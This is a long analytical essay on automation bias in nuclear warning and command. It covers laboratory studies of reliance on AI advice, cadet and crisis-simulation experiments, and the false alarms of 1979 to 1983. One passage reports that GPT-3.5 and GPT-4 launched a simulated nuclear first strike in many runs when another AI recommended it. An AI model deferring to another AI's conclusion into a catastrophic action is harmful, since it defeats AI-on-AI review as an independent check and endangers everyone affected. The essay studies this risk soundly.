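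### Pressure from the clock

Experiments have found that time pressure can increase or decrease people's reliance on automated advice. Someone in a hurry might accept the computer's answer because it is readily available, or ignore it because reading it takes time.

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. People under time pressure were more likely to go along with the aid. The paper calls this dependence, but the experiment measured reliance. The extra reliance improved people's results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was unreliable.

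*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes a related experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice found that the benefit of time pressure was smaller when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people could then do well without help.

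In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2022), Rieger and Manzey found that time pressure never improved overall performance. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage, and worked either unaided or with an aid of high or low reliability. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The aid did reduce the harm from time pressure, but only when people inspected the image before seeing the advice.

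*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the order of advice more directly. Online workers chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of logical rules. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI gave the best answer about 60 per cent of the time, and always copying it would have produced an average score of 0.70. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a 60-second countdown for each puzzle and some without. People could keep working after the countdown ran out.

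| Help from the AI | Average score, without and with countdown | Seconds per puzzle, without and with countdown | Share of poor advice matched, without and with countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | Not applicable |
| Advice shown first | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 0.41, 0.59 |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 0.36, 0.44 |

The last column shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best. This probably overstates reliance somewhat, because a person could make the same mistake as the AI without being influenced by it. When the advice came first, the countdown raised the figure from 41 to 59 per cent, a statistically significant increase.

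With the countdown, the average score of people who saw the advice first fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while the average score of people without any AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Copying the AI blindly would therefore have raised the average unaided person's score by 0.04 without the countdown and by 0.19 with it. Relying more on a fallible tool can be sensible in a hurry, because unaided judgement may deteriorate faster than the tool does. A deadline can also create a need for a tool without anyone losing skill, as happened in this experiment. If a job required a score of 0.6, the average unaided person would have met the standard without the countdown and failed with it.

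This second result needs some caution because, in the smaller experiment, with 159 people, unaided scores were almost the same with and without a countdown, at 0.59 and 0.58. The rise in over-reliance on advice shown first, from 51 to 56 per cent, was not statistically significant.

In the smaller experiment, by contrast, each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the countdown. People who began without it worked slowly at first, but once they had worked against the clock, they stayed fast even after the countdown disappeared. This may have hidden part of the effect of time pressure. Warning crews might similarly carry habits from their fastest drills into crises that leave more time. However, the session lasted only 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a habit would last until the following week.

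Showing the advice second reduced the matching of poor advice under pressure from 59 to 44 per cent, with much the same average score. But people took 14 seconds, or about a third, longer per puzzle. A warning team with three minutes to report might not accept that delay at every step, especially if its commanders had brought in the tool to save time.

Swaroop and colleagues suggest that a recommendation acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust, and that people in a hurry stop adjusting too soon. Anchoring could also explain why a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues, in which people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, seems to point the other way. As Swaroop and colleagues summarise the findings, less time for the first answer did not consistently raise reliance on the AI, and less time to reconsider after seeing its advice usually lowered reliance. Those people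 may have been anchored on their own first answer. If so, people in a hurry tend to stick with whatever they see or decide first, and a warning crew's reliance on software would depend heavily on whether the crew forms a view from the sensor data before seeing the software's assessment.

That explanation doesn't fit *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), which also made people answer before seeing the AI's advice. In the study, 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. In one condition, people earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. The time limit made them less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed, and slightly lowered their overall accuracy. Earlier research had put human accuracy on these reviews at 55 per cent, barely better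 than guessing, so the participants had little reason to defend their first answers.

The time limit was not very tight. People took about 30 seconds per review in the other conditions and about 20 with the timer running. Some participants also saw explanations of the advice written by ChatGPT, which could produce a plausible argument for either verdict. These explanations improved people's use of the advice when there was no extra pressure, but the benefit disappeared under the time limit. Haduong and Smith say that pressure made people rely on the AI more, but people with explanations also became worse at accepting correct advice, which looks more like a general loss of judgement than a simple shift towards the machine.

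Two studies used tasks closer to professional work. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. Their average reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. The comparison used averages across 560 estimates, and the difference is too small to be strong evidence on its own. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System for Strike Planning* (Boussemart and colleagues, 2009), the time limits became tighter towards the end of a simulated mission. People used the automation significantly more often, but how they solved the problem did not change significantly.

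Together, the experiments make it likely that a hurried crew would rely more on software that presents its assessment first. Whether this helps depends on how good the software's assessment is compared with one the crew could make in the same few minutes. None of the studies supports a general rule that people under pressure defer to machines.

### The effort of checking

In a 2016 systematic review, Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking, although researchers had tended to think it arose mainly when people did several tasks at once. They argued that the difficulty of verification helps to explain when the bias appears. Checking a tool is much harder for someone who has to read several sources, remember them and work out what they imply than for someone who can glance at a gauge.

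This would reconcile two of the earlier results. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment, people with nothing else to do caught the automated routine's failures because each check was easy. Skitka's students also had easy checks, but they had other work. A warning crew with a 12-source summary might face laborious checks while also answering calls. More sensors could then make the crew's picture more complete but also make the crew less likely to check it against the data.

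Difficulty also affected people differently in the alien puzzles. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how often they matched the AI's poor advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who matched it more often scored 55 per cent when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. Those who matched it less often gained little from answering first. People who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session mostly did so in the second half too, so an average for a whole crew could hide one or two officers who hardly check the advice.

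A tool can also make checking harder by doing more of the job. Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis of the effects of automating more of a task. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed and understood the situation less well. These harms were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting an action.

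For a warning crew, that would suggest more caution about software that recommends a response than about software that merges radar tracks, though software that summarizes data can fall between the two. Onnasch's result also means that routine exercises, in which the software works, would mostly show its benefits, and its drawbacks would appear only in exercises where it failed.

### How far the results carry over

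Most participants in these studies were students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for course credit or a few dollars. Missile-warning officers train for their work, know the equipment and understand the possible consequences of a mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are also vulnerable, so it would be unwise to dismiss the findings on these grounds, but this doesn't show that experts make as many errors as students.

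Higher stakes might encourage more checking. Haduong and Smith tested this by telling participants that, for a third of the reviews, they would lose 80 cents for each wrong answer. People spent 40 per cent longer on their first judgement of those reviews and 10 per cent longer considering the advice, but their overall accuracy barely changed. Such a small penalty is weak evidence about nuclear war, but the result shows that taking more care over a decision need not make it more accurate, particularly for people who have no good way of telling whether the advice is right.

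The difference in failure rates is probably more important. The aid used by Skitka's students failed every five or six minutes, and Haduong and Smith's AI was wrong on half the reviews. A missile-warning system with similar error rates would be useless. Because people find it harder to stay alert for rare failures, the experiments may underestimate how often a crew would miss a real launch that its software had failed to flag or had labelled a harmless test.

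The laboratory results may also overestimate how readily a crew would accept a false warning of attack. Skitka's students responded to 100 events in little more than an hour, so following an instruction was routine. A report of incoming missiles would be highly unusual, and experienced officers would have strong reasons to doubt it. The results therefore give more reason to worry that a crew would accept false reassurance, which looks like any other quiet shift, than that it would accept a false alarm.

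The sessions were also short, from about 20 minutes to two hours. They show how people behave with a particular aid under set conditions, but nobody had time to forget an older method, lose experienced colleagues or rewrite a checklist. The unaided groups come closest to measuring dependence because they show what people can do without the tool, but experimenters assigned them to work without it from the start. To study drift, experimenters would have to start with people who could do the job by hand, let them use the tool for months or years, and then take it away.

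## Experiments with military cadets and simulated nuclear crises

No public experiment seems to have followed a warning crew in this way. A few studies come closer to nuclear command than the experiments with luggage X-rays and alien medicines, because they tested future army officers or put people in charge of an imaginary nuclear crisis. Their results seem to conflict at first. Military cadets mostly resisted wrong advice from an AI, but in one simulated crisis nearly a third of the people who had come to trust an AI launched a nuclear strike that it wrongly recommended.

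### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were taking a required introductory course in international relations. In May 2025 the course director emailed 529 cadets in the course and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part.

Each cadet decided whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper and the shape of its wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, the cadets did ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. Some features were partly hidden, and in the five harder rounds one could be hidden completely.

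In most rounds, the cadets then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the AI or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They decided at random whether the recommendation would be correct, so the description did not predict its accuracy.

The comparison group was 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had been to university. They had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024).

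Kahn and colleagues focused on the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer that the AI gave | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
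| Estimated rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates in the last row are about twice those in the third because they leave out the rounds in which the AI was right. The AI's advice was wrong in roughly 50 of every 100 easier rounds in which it was given. Cadets switched to the wrong answer in about four of those 50, or 8 per cent, and civilians in about nine, or 18 per cent. The estimates in the last row also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it, but this changed them little. The higher figures are the relevant ones for judging how a crew might respond to a bad output.

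The rates for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Both groups seem to have rejected it nearly half the time, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that military training does not reduce algorithm aversion. But they counted people as following the AI only if they changed their answer to match it, and the totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice, so people who already agreed with the AI may have been counted as rejecting its advice.

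If so, the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the 229 "rejections" would mean that cadets refused correct advice about nine times out of ten. That is hard to believe of people who had scored 77 per cent in practice. Most had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. A cadet who was right from the start and a civilian who kept a wrong answer would both count as rejecting the advice, so the similar percentages do not show that the groups were equally averse to AI.

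The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more skeptical that it is more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their model gives little support to the idea that experience with AI helped, because neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it significantly predicted errors after controlling for which group a person belonged to. Other military training, the way the academy selects its cadets, or greater effort could also explain the gap.

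Another problem is that the civilians answered in 2022, before AI chatbots were in wide use, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. Their argument seems weaker for university-educated people under 25, who have taken up AI faster than most. Civilians tested in 2025 might have trusted the AI more, or might have learned from experience that it makes mistakes.

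Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent of the time when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' greater trust in tested advisers as well calibrated, and tested tools usually do deserve more trust. But any warning software that a nuclear force adopted would presumably have been tested extensively, so the cadets' low average rate of changing answers may understate how readily they would defer to it.

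The experiment also tested only commission errors. People always gave an answer before they saw any advice, and when no advice came they had no chance to reconsider. The experiment therefore can't show how prone cadets are to omission errors, which would matter most if a warning tool failed to detect a launch.

In the full survey of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. A short course meant to protect crews from relying too much on AI might therefore make complete beginners more willing to defer to it, though the survey compared different people at one moment and can't show how any of them would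 change as they learned. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was as likely to be right as wrong.

### A simulated crisis with North Korea

In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao Burga summarises an experiment he ran for his unpublished undergraduate thesis, which asked people to make decisions about nuclear war itself. He wrote the thesis at Brown University, according to *Tao Burga*, his staff profile at the AI policy institute IAPS.

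The 113 participants each faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. One indicator might show nothing abnormal, for example, while another showed a sudden silence in North Korean communications. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

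Some participants worked without AI. The others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Burga had written the assessments himself to control when they would be wrong. For one group, the AI was reliable in all four early crises. For another, it failed once, giving an absurdly high estimate of the danger in a plainly low-risk crisis.

In the last crisis, which was the main test, the indicators did not suggest much danger, but the AI gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean attack and recommended striking first. Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail.

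The AI based its assessment only on the same 25 indicators that everyone could read. Participants who deferred to it overruled the evidence in front of them because it had succeeded four times before. A real warning officer would have more data than anyone could read in the time available, and so could not rule out that the software had found something real.

The groups were small. The percentages are consistent with 11 launches among 35 people with the reliable AI, 3 among 34 without AI, and 4 among 44 who had seen the AI fail. If three of the 11 had not launched, the difference from the group without AI would not have been statistically significant by the usual test. About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and only 9 per cent had any link to the military.

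The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a human. Burga acknowledges that a trusted intelligence analyst might have swayed people just as easily, in which case the result would show deference to advisers in general and not automation bias. The West Point experiment did include human advisers, and the cadets treated them much like the AI, which makes this explanation more plausible. Even if it is correct, a force that replaces its analysts with software could still end up deferring to the software.

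Burga gave the same crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without the AI assessment, neither model launched in the last crisis. With the reliable AI's assessment, GPT-3.5 launched in 90 per cent of runs and GPT-4 in 40 per cent. Both models are obsolete, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they are a reason to be wary of a safeguard in which one AI reviews another's conclusion. For the review to be an independent check, the second AI would at least have to form its own assessment before seeing the first one.

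### Seeing the tool fail

In the thesis's most hopeful result, one earlier failure by the tool seemed to protect people almost completely. Burga recommends that nuclear operators experience simulated failures in training. This would go further than Skitka's lesson about errors, which reduced only one kind of mistake. Watching a tool make an absurd mistake may be more persuasive than hearing that it could, although the two experiments are too different to compare directly.

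It is unclear how long the protection would last. The participants saw the failure only a few minutes before the test. A warning officer might see one in a training course and then watch the real tool perform well for two years. Officers would also know that an instructor had arranged the failure, and might reasonably decide that it was irrelevant to the tool they used every day.

The remedy might also work only for failures like the one people have seen. In both the early failure and the final test, the AI exaggerated the danger. People who have learned to distrust alarms may be no better at noticing an attack the software has missed. They might even get worse at it if they came to believe that the tool errs only by exaggerating danger.

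The launch rates also do not show that people became better at telling good advice from bad. The AI's warning in the last crisis was false, so anyone who had stopped listening to the AI would have got it right. To distinguish better judgment from general distrust of the AI, instructors would have to follow the simulated failure with both true and false warnings. If officers began to reject both, the course would have replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion. This might still reduce the risk of an accidental launch, but commanders who wanted to be able to respond to a real attack would be unlikely to accept it.

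### A president with fifteen minutes

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute studied the same kind of decision in virtual reality. Their simulation, *The Nuclear Biscuit*, takes its name from the nickname for the president's code card. It recreates the conditions in which a president would use whatever information and options the system supplied, but it does not test an AI tool.

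The participant wears a headset and plays the president of the United States. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes how an alarm sounds, an officer leads the president to a secure facility, and a 15-minute countdown starts. Reports of an incoming missile attack arrive during the countdown. The president can choose between retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a page from Kütt's institute, IFSH. The simulation ends when a military aide shows the codes needed to order the launch.

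Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021, according to a project page from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which worked with them on the simulation. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. The professionals probably resemble a president's advisers more than the participants in most of the experiments described so far do, though few of the professionals would have rehearsed the procedure.

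In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a *Guardian* report that the International Society for Presence Research reposted, Kütt said that the great majority of people had picked one of the three retaliation options and that very few had decided not to respond. Weiner added that people wished they knew more, or found something unclear, but felt pressure to decide anyway.

An interview is a weak source for an experimental result, and Kütt was describing the people who had taken part by then. According to the abstract of a later seminar, also from the Program on Science and Global Security, the work consisted of one experiment and two controlled observations, and the results cast doubt on whether a president facing an incoming strike would decide in the rational way that American policy assumes. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the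 interviews afterwards in a public archive, with release delayed until December 2025. Other researchers could use these to count the choices and see what reasons participants gave.

Time pressure may not be the main reason so many people retaliated. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente write in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that many people choose not to launch when a menu lists that option, but most choose some form of retaliation when the menu omits it. Their reading list includes an unpublished manuscript on this question by Weiner, Kütt and three others. Slovic and colleagues argue that the option of waiting to verify the attack should appear on the same page as the strikes, in the same format.

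If they are right, software that prepared a president's options could influence the decision just by leaving out the option of waiting, even if it recommended nothing and made no factual errors. A president with plenty of time could ask what was missing, but one with a few minutes might depend on the listed options because there was no time to think of others. Software could also change the list from one crisis to the next, which would make an omission harder to spot in advance than on a printed menu.

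### Why cadets resisted and others launched

The West Point experiment and the North Korea simulation produced seemingly conflicting results about how easily an AI can mislead people, but they differ in so many ways that both results could be right. The most obvious difference is the participants. On the same aircraft task, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, so some of the gap between the two results might disappear if cadets took Burga's test.

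The tasks also differed in how hard the advice was to check. An officer can compare a wing tip with a diagram in a few seconds. To reject the AI's estimate of the risk of war, participants had to weigh 25 indicators against one another, with no diagram to consult. Lyell and Coiera associated this kind of laborious verification with automation bias. The cadets also answered before they saw any advice, whereas Burga's participants saw the AI's assessment before they decided. In the alien puzzles, answering first made participants less likely to match poor advice.

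Experience with the tool may matter most for drift. The cadets read a sentence about how well tested their adviser was, but they saw no run of successes in the main rounds. Burga's participants who saw the AI prove reliable in four crises were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Those who had seen it fail behaved much like those with no AI. A few minutes of experience seems to have changed how much people relied on the tool, even though everyone saw the same indicators. Warning crews might see the tool succeed for years, which would probably be more persuasive, though they would also have time to learn its weaknesses.

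Researchers could separate these explanations by varying one factor at a time. They could give cadets and civilians the same North Korean crises, with advice from either a human or an AI. They could also add a run of correct advice to the aircraft task, with feedback after each round, and see whether cadets became more willing to accept a wrong identification.

### Following the same crews for months

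None of this would show whether people had become dependent on the tool. Most of Burga's participants in the group without AI declined to launch, so participants could evidently do the task without it. Those who had the tool relied on it because it was available. To observe dependence developing unnoticed, researchers would have to follow the same crews for months, preferably years.

Experimenters would first test every crew without the tool, then give it to some crews, chosen at random, and make the others wait. This would help separate the tool's effect from the effects of staff turnover or a busy year. From time to time, they would plant errors in the tool's output or take the tool away.

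Testing crews without the tool every month could prevent the loss of skill that the researchers want to measure, because each test would give the crews practice in the old method. The researchers could instead test some crews after three months, others after six and the rest after a year, and compare the groups.

The researchers would also have to let commanders change deadlines, staffing and training as they normally would, and record each change. Most laboratory experiments hold these constant for good reasons, but doing so here would leave out much of the process described earlier. Suppose the invented crew from the earlier example slows from 140 seconds by hand to 150 over a year, while its deadline falls from 180 seconds to 120. Slower work accounts for only 10 of the 70 seconds of margin the crew loses, so a test of skill alone would miss most of the reason the crew now needs the tool.

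Secrecy would make such a study difficult in a real warning centre, but researchers could run one in a simulator with reservists or trainee controllers. The European Leadership Network (2026), a security think tank, has used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis in a workshop on human and machine bias. Running a simulator with the same teams every week for a year would be expensive, and it would require people to play commanders who have their own reasons to want faster reports.

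## Case histories from nuclear forces

Nobody seems to have published a study of that kind, so the nearest substitute is the record of what has gone wrong in real nuclear forces. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet officers had to decide several times whether to believe computer warnings of an attack. In the same years, Soviet intelligence ran a computer model meant to show when an American strike was becoming more likely. The mistaken flight of American nuclear missiles in 2007 is also useful because it shows that crews' habits can drift far from the rules without automation.

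### Exercise data on a live screen, 1979

On 9 November 1979 the missile warning display at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass Soviet attack that was part of a test scenario. In a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House covering memo, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the NORAD staff could not tell at first that the picture was false, so they started their alert procedures. An officer at the Pentagon command center called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president.

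Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, saw the problem within 60 seconds. They received some data directly from the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version, and the two did not match. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but radars that were working normally had detected none. Brown wrote that the conference conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's formal assessment at eight minutes.

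By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's guide to the declassified records. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. Brown's report is the better source because it dates from the same month, although he had an interest in reassuring the president.

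The cause is less certain than most retellings suggest. NORAD was testing software on its new computers when the simulated attack somehow crossed into the live display, and its commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Early press reports had mistakenly blamed somebody for loading the wrong tape. The State Department's *National Security Policy*, a collection of official documents, shows that Carter's deputy national security adviser called Brown's explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball". Carter wrote on the explanation that Brown should have told him immediately.

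NORAD officials had seen the danger of testing on live computers and had asked for a separate machine, but did not get one for lack of funds. As in the ferry disaster that Rasmussen analysed, a local saving had reduced the safety margin. After the alarm, the Air Force found $16 million for a separate test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

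Brown also forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning, and told Carter that this had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Less than four months later, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a new radar site reported a simulated target as a real one on 5 March, and an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position on 6 March. Staff recognised both errors quickly, helped on 6 March by the testers having warned everyone 72 hours in advance, and no forces reacted. Neither error happened in exactly the same way as the November one, so Brown's ban may have worked as written, but it covered only one of several ways test data could enter the system as real.

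### The faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines between them were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report, traces the June alarms to a chip in a communications device that randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

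A routine message filled with zeros was meant to confirm that the circuit was working, but nobody had arranged to check that the outgoing message matched the data NORAD had put into it. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown explained to Carter that NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never displayed the false numbers. The routine message could therefore carry a false attack warning that the people at NORAD couldn't see.

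The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and another command post's display showed 9,000. Officers dismissed the numbers, and NORAD began a technical investigation. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data caused by equipment faults, but its spokesmen guessed that such incidents happened two or three times a year.

The fault returned on 3 June. On his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the night from several official accounts. The accounts disagree in places, so some of the times are approximate.

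| Minutes after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 3 to 4 | NORAD reports no detections, and SAC tells crews to shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
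| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a first conference |
| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack |
| 32 to 33 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert |

Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that staff at every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and they differed from post to post. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

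It is puzzling, then, that the incident lasted more than half an hour. Hart and Goldwater say that the duty officer called the higher conference to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous, since NORAD seems to have reported several times by then that there was no attack. The higher conference set off its own precautions, including the launch of the Pacific aircraft. Officers had judged the warning false before the aircraft took off, but people who didn't believe the display were still carrying out actions it had started, and the aircraft stayed up for several hours.

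SAC's duty officer also had standing instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any indication of attack, because the aircraft would have only minutes to escape. This reliance did not develop unnoticed, because someone in authority had decided to accept a few unnecessary engine starts rather than risk losing the bombers on the ground.

The instruction mattered again on 6 June. NORAD had put its computers back into the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and had installed a software change to catch it. When the false numbers appeared, the change did not immediately identify them, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Like the participants in Burga's experiment who had seen the AI fail, SAC's officers had a recent reason to doubt the system, but their orders gave them little discretion to act on that doubt. A simulated failure in training might change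 officers' beliefs about a tool without changing the steps on their checklist.

Afterwards, NORAD added a display of its own outgoing messages and software that compared each message with the data behind it. It also replaced the zero-filled warning with a plain line-check message. SAC's duty officer would now, under most conditions, compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that a permanent secure telephone link joined the command centers. In the meantime, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This avoided the fault, but NORAD lost some of the displays it used for detailed attack assessment.

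Doubts remained about the diagnosis. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had not managed to make the suspected chip fail again, and Podvig points out that stray twos don't explain displays of six or 9,000 missiles.

One of these alarms may also have come close to reaching the president. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, an aide phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning, waking him to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide phoned again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the episode to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980. Gates's reference to exercise tapes fits November, but the hour fits June, when the alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski also depended on a second source of evidence.

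### Petrov's judgement, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that an American missile had left its silo, and then reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors. The story became public only in the 1990s, and most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave many years later.

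By his account, the computer gave the warning its highest level of reliability, and he could find no malfunction. He could ask the operators who watched the satellite's images, and they had seen no launch. But he told the BBC in 2013 that the rules required him to base his decision on the computer's readings, and that the operators were only a supporting service. Ground radars could not provide an independent check for several more minutes, because they could not detect a missile until it had risen above their horizon.

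Petrov therefore relied largely on his idea of what an attack would look like. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and imperfect. He later said that he had not been certain until some 23 minutes had passed and nothing had landed.

Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. In the popular version, his report was the only thing that prevented a Soviet launch. In other accounts, the system automatically passed the alert to higher headquarters, whatever he said. Russia's mission to the United Nations insisted in 2006 that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch would have required confirmation from other systems. Podvig also says the story is more complicated than the popular version. Petrov's judgement could still have helped calm his superiors, but without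 the Soviet records, no one can say what they would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

His reasoning could also have misled him. If the satellites had falsely reported 2,000 missiles, as SAC's display did in 1980, the warning would have matched his picture of a real attack. A small real attack would have looked to him like a fault.

Petrov was an engineer who had helped write the system's operating instructions, so he had the advantage that Bainbridge saw in an automated system's first supervisors. Soviet engineers later reduced the risk of the same error by checking the satellites' reports against those of a satellite in a different orbit. Petrov said that his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not filling in his log during the alarm. If so, the episode also fits Sagan's point about blame and honest reporting.

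### The RYaN model

RYaN was a Soviet intelligence programme, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB, the Soviet security service, began it in 1981 and told its officers abroad to watch for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike. The signs included senior officials working late at defence ministries and changes in the collection of blood for hospitals.

A computer model accompanied the watch. The main public description of the model comes from a February 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government declassified the 109-page review in 2015, according to *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, a newspaper article reposted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico.

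According to the board, the model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The model's designers considered the Soviet Union reasonably safe from a first strike if it scored at least 60, and by 1984 its score had reportedly fallen to about 45.

The computer's score was based on its designers' assumption that a weaker Soviet Union was more likely to be attacked, not on a measurement of American intentions. A reader who had forgotten this could have mistaken a falling score for new evidence of danger.

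The human reports in the wider programme had a related weakness. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues sent Moscow the alarming observations it had asked for, even though they did not believe them. Moscow could then take the reports as confirmation of its fears. Better software would not have helped much, because the officers had learned to report what their superiors expected.

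How far the model influenced Soviet leaders is unclear. The board reported that the results went regularly to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, but no published record seems to show a leader making a particular decision because of a score. East German intelligence files, which historians have translated, confirm that the KGB took the search for warning signs seriously and shared long lists of them with its allies. The files contain much more about how the system collected information than about what the Politburo did with it.

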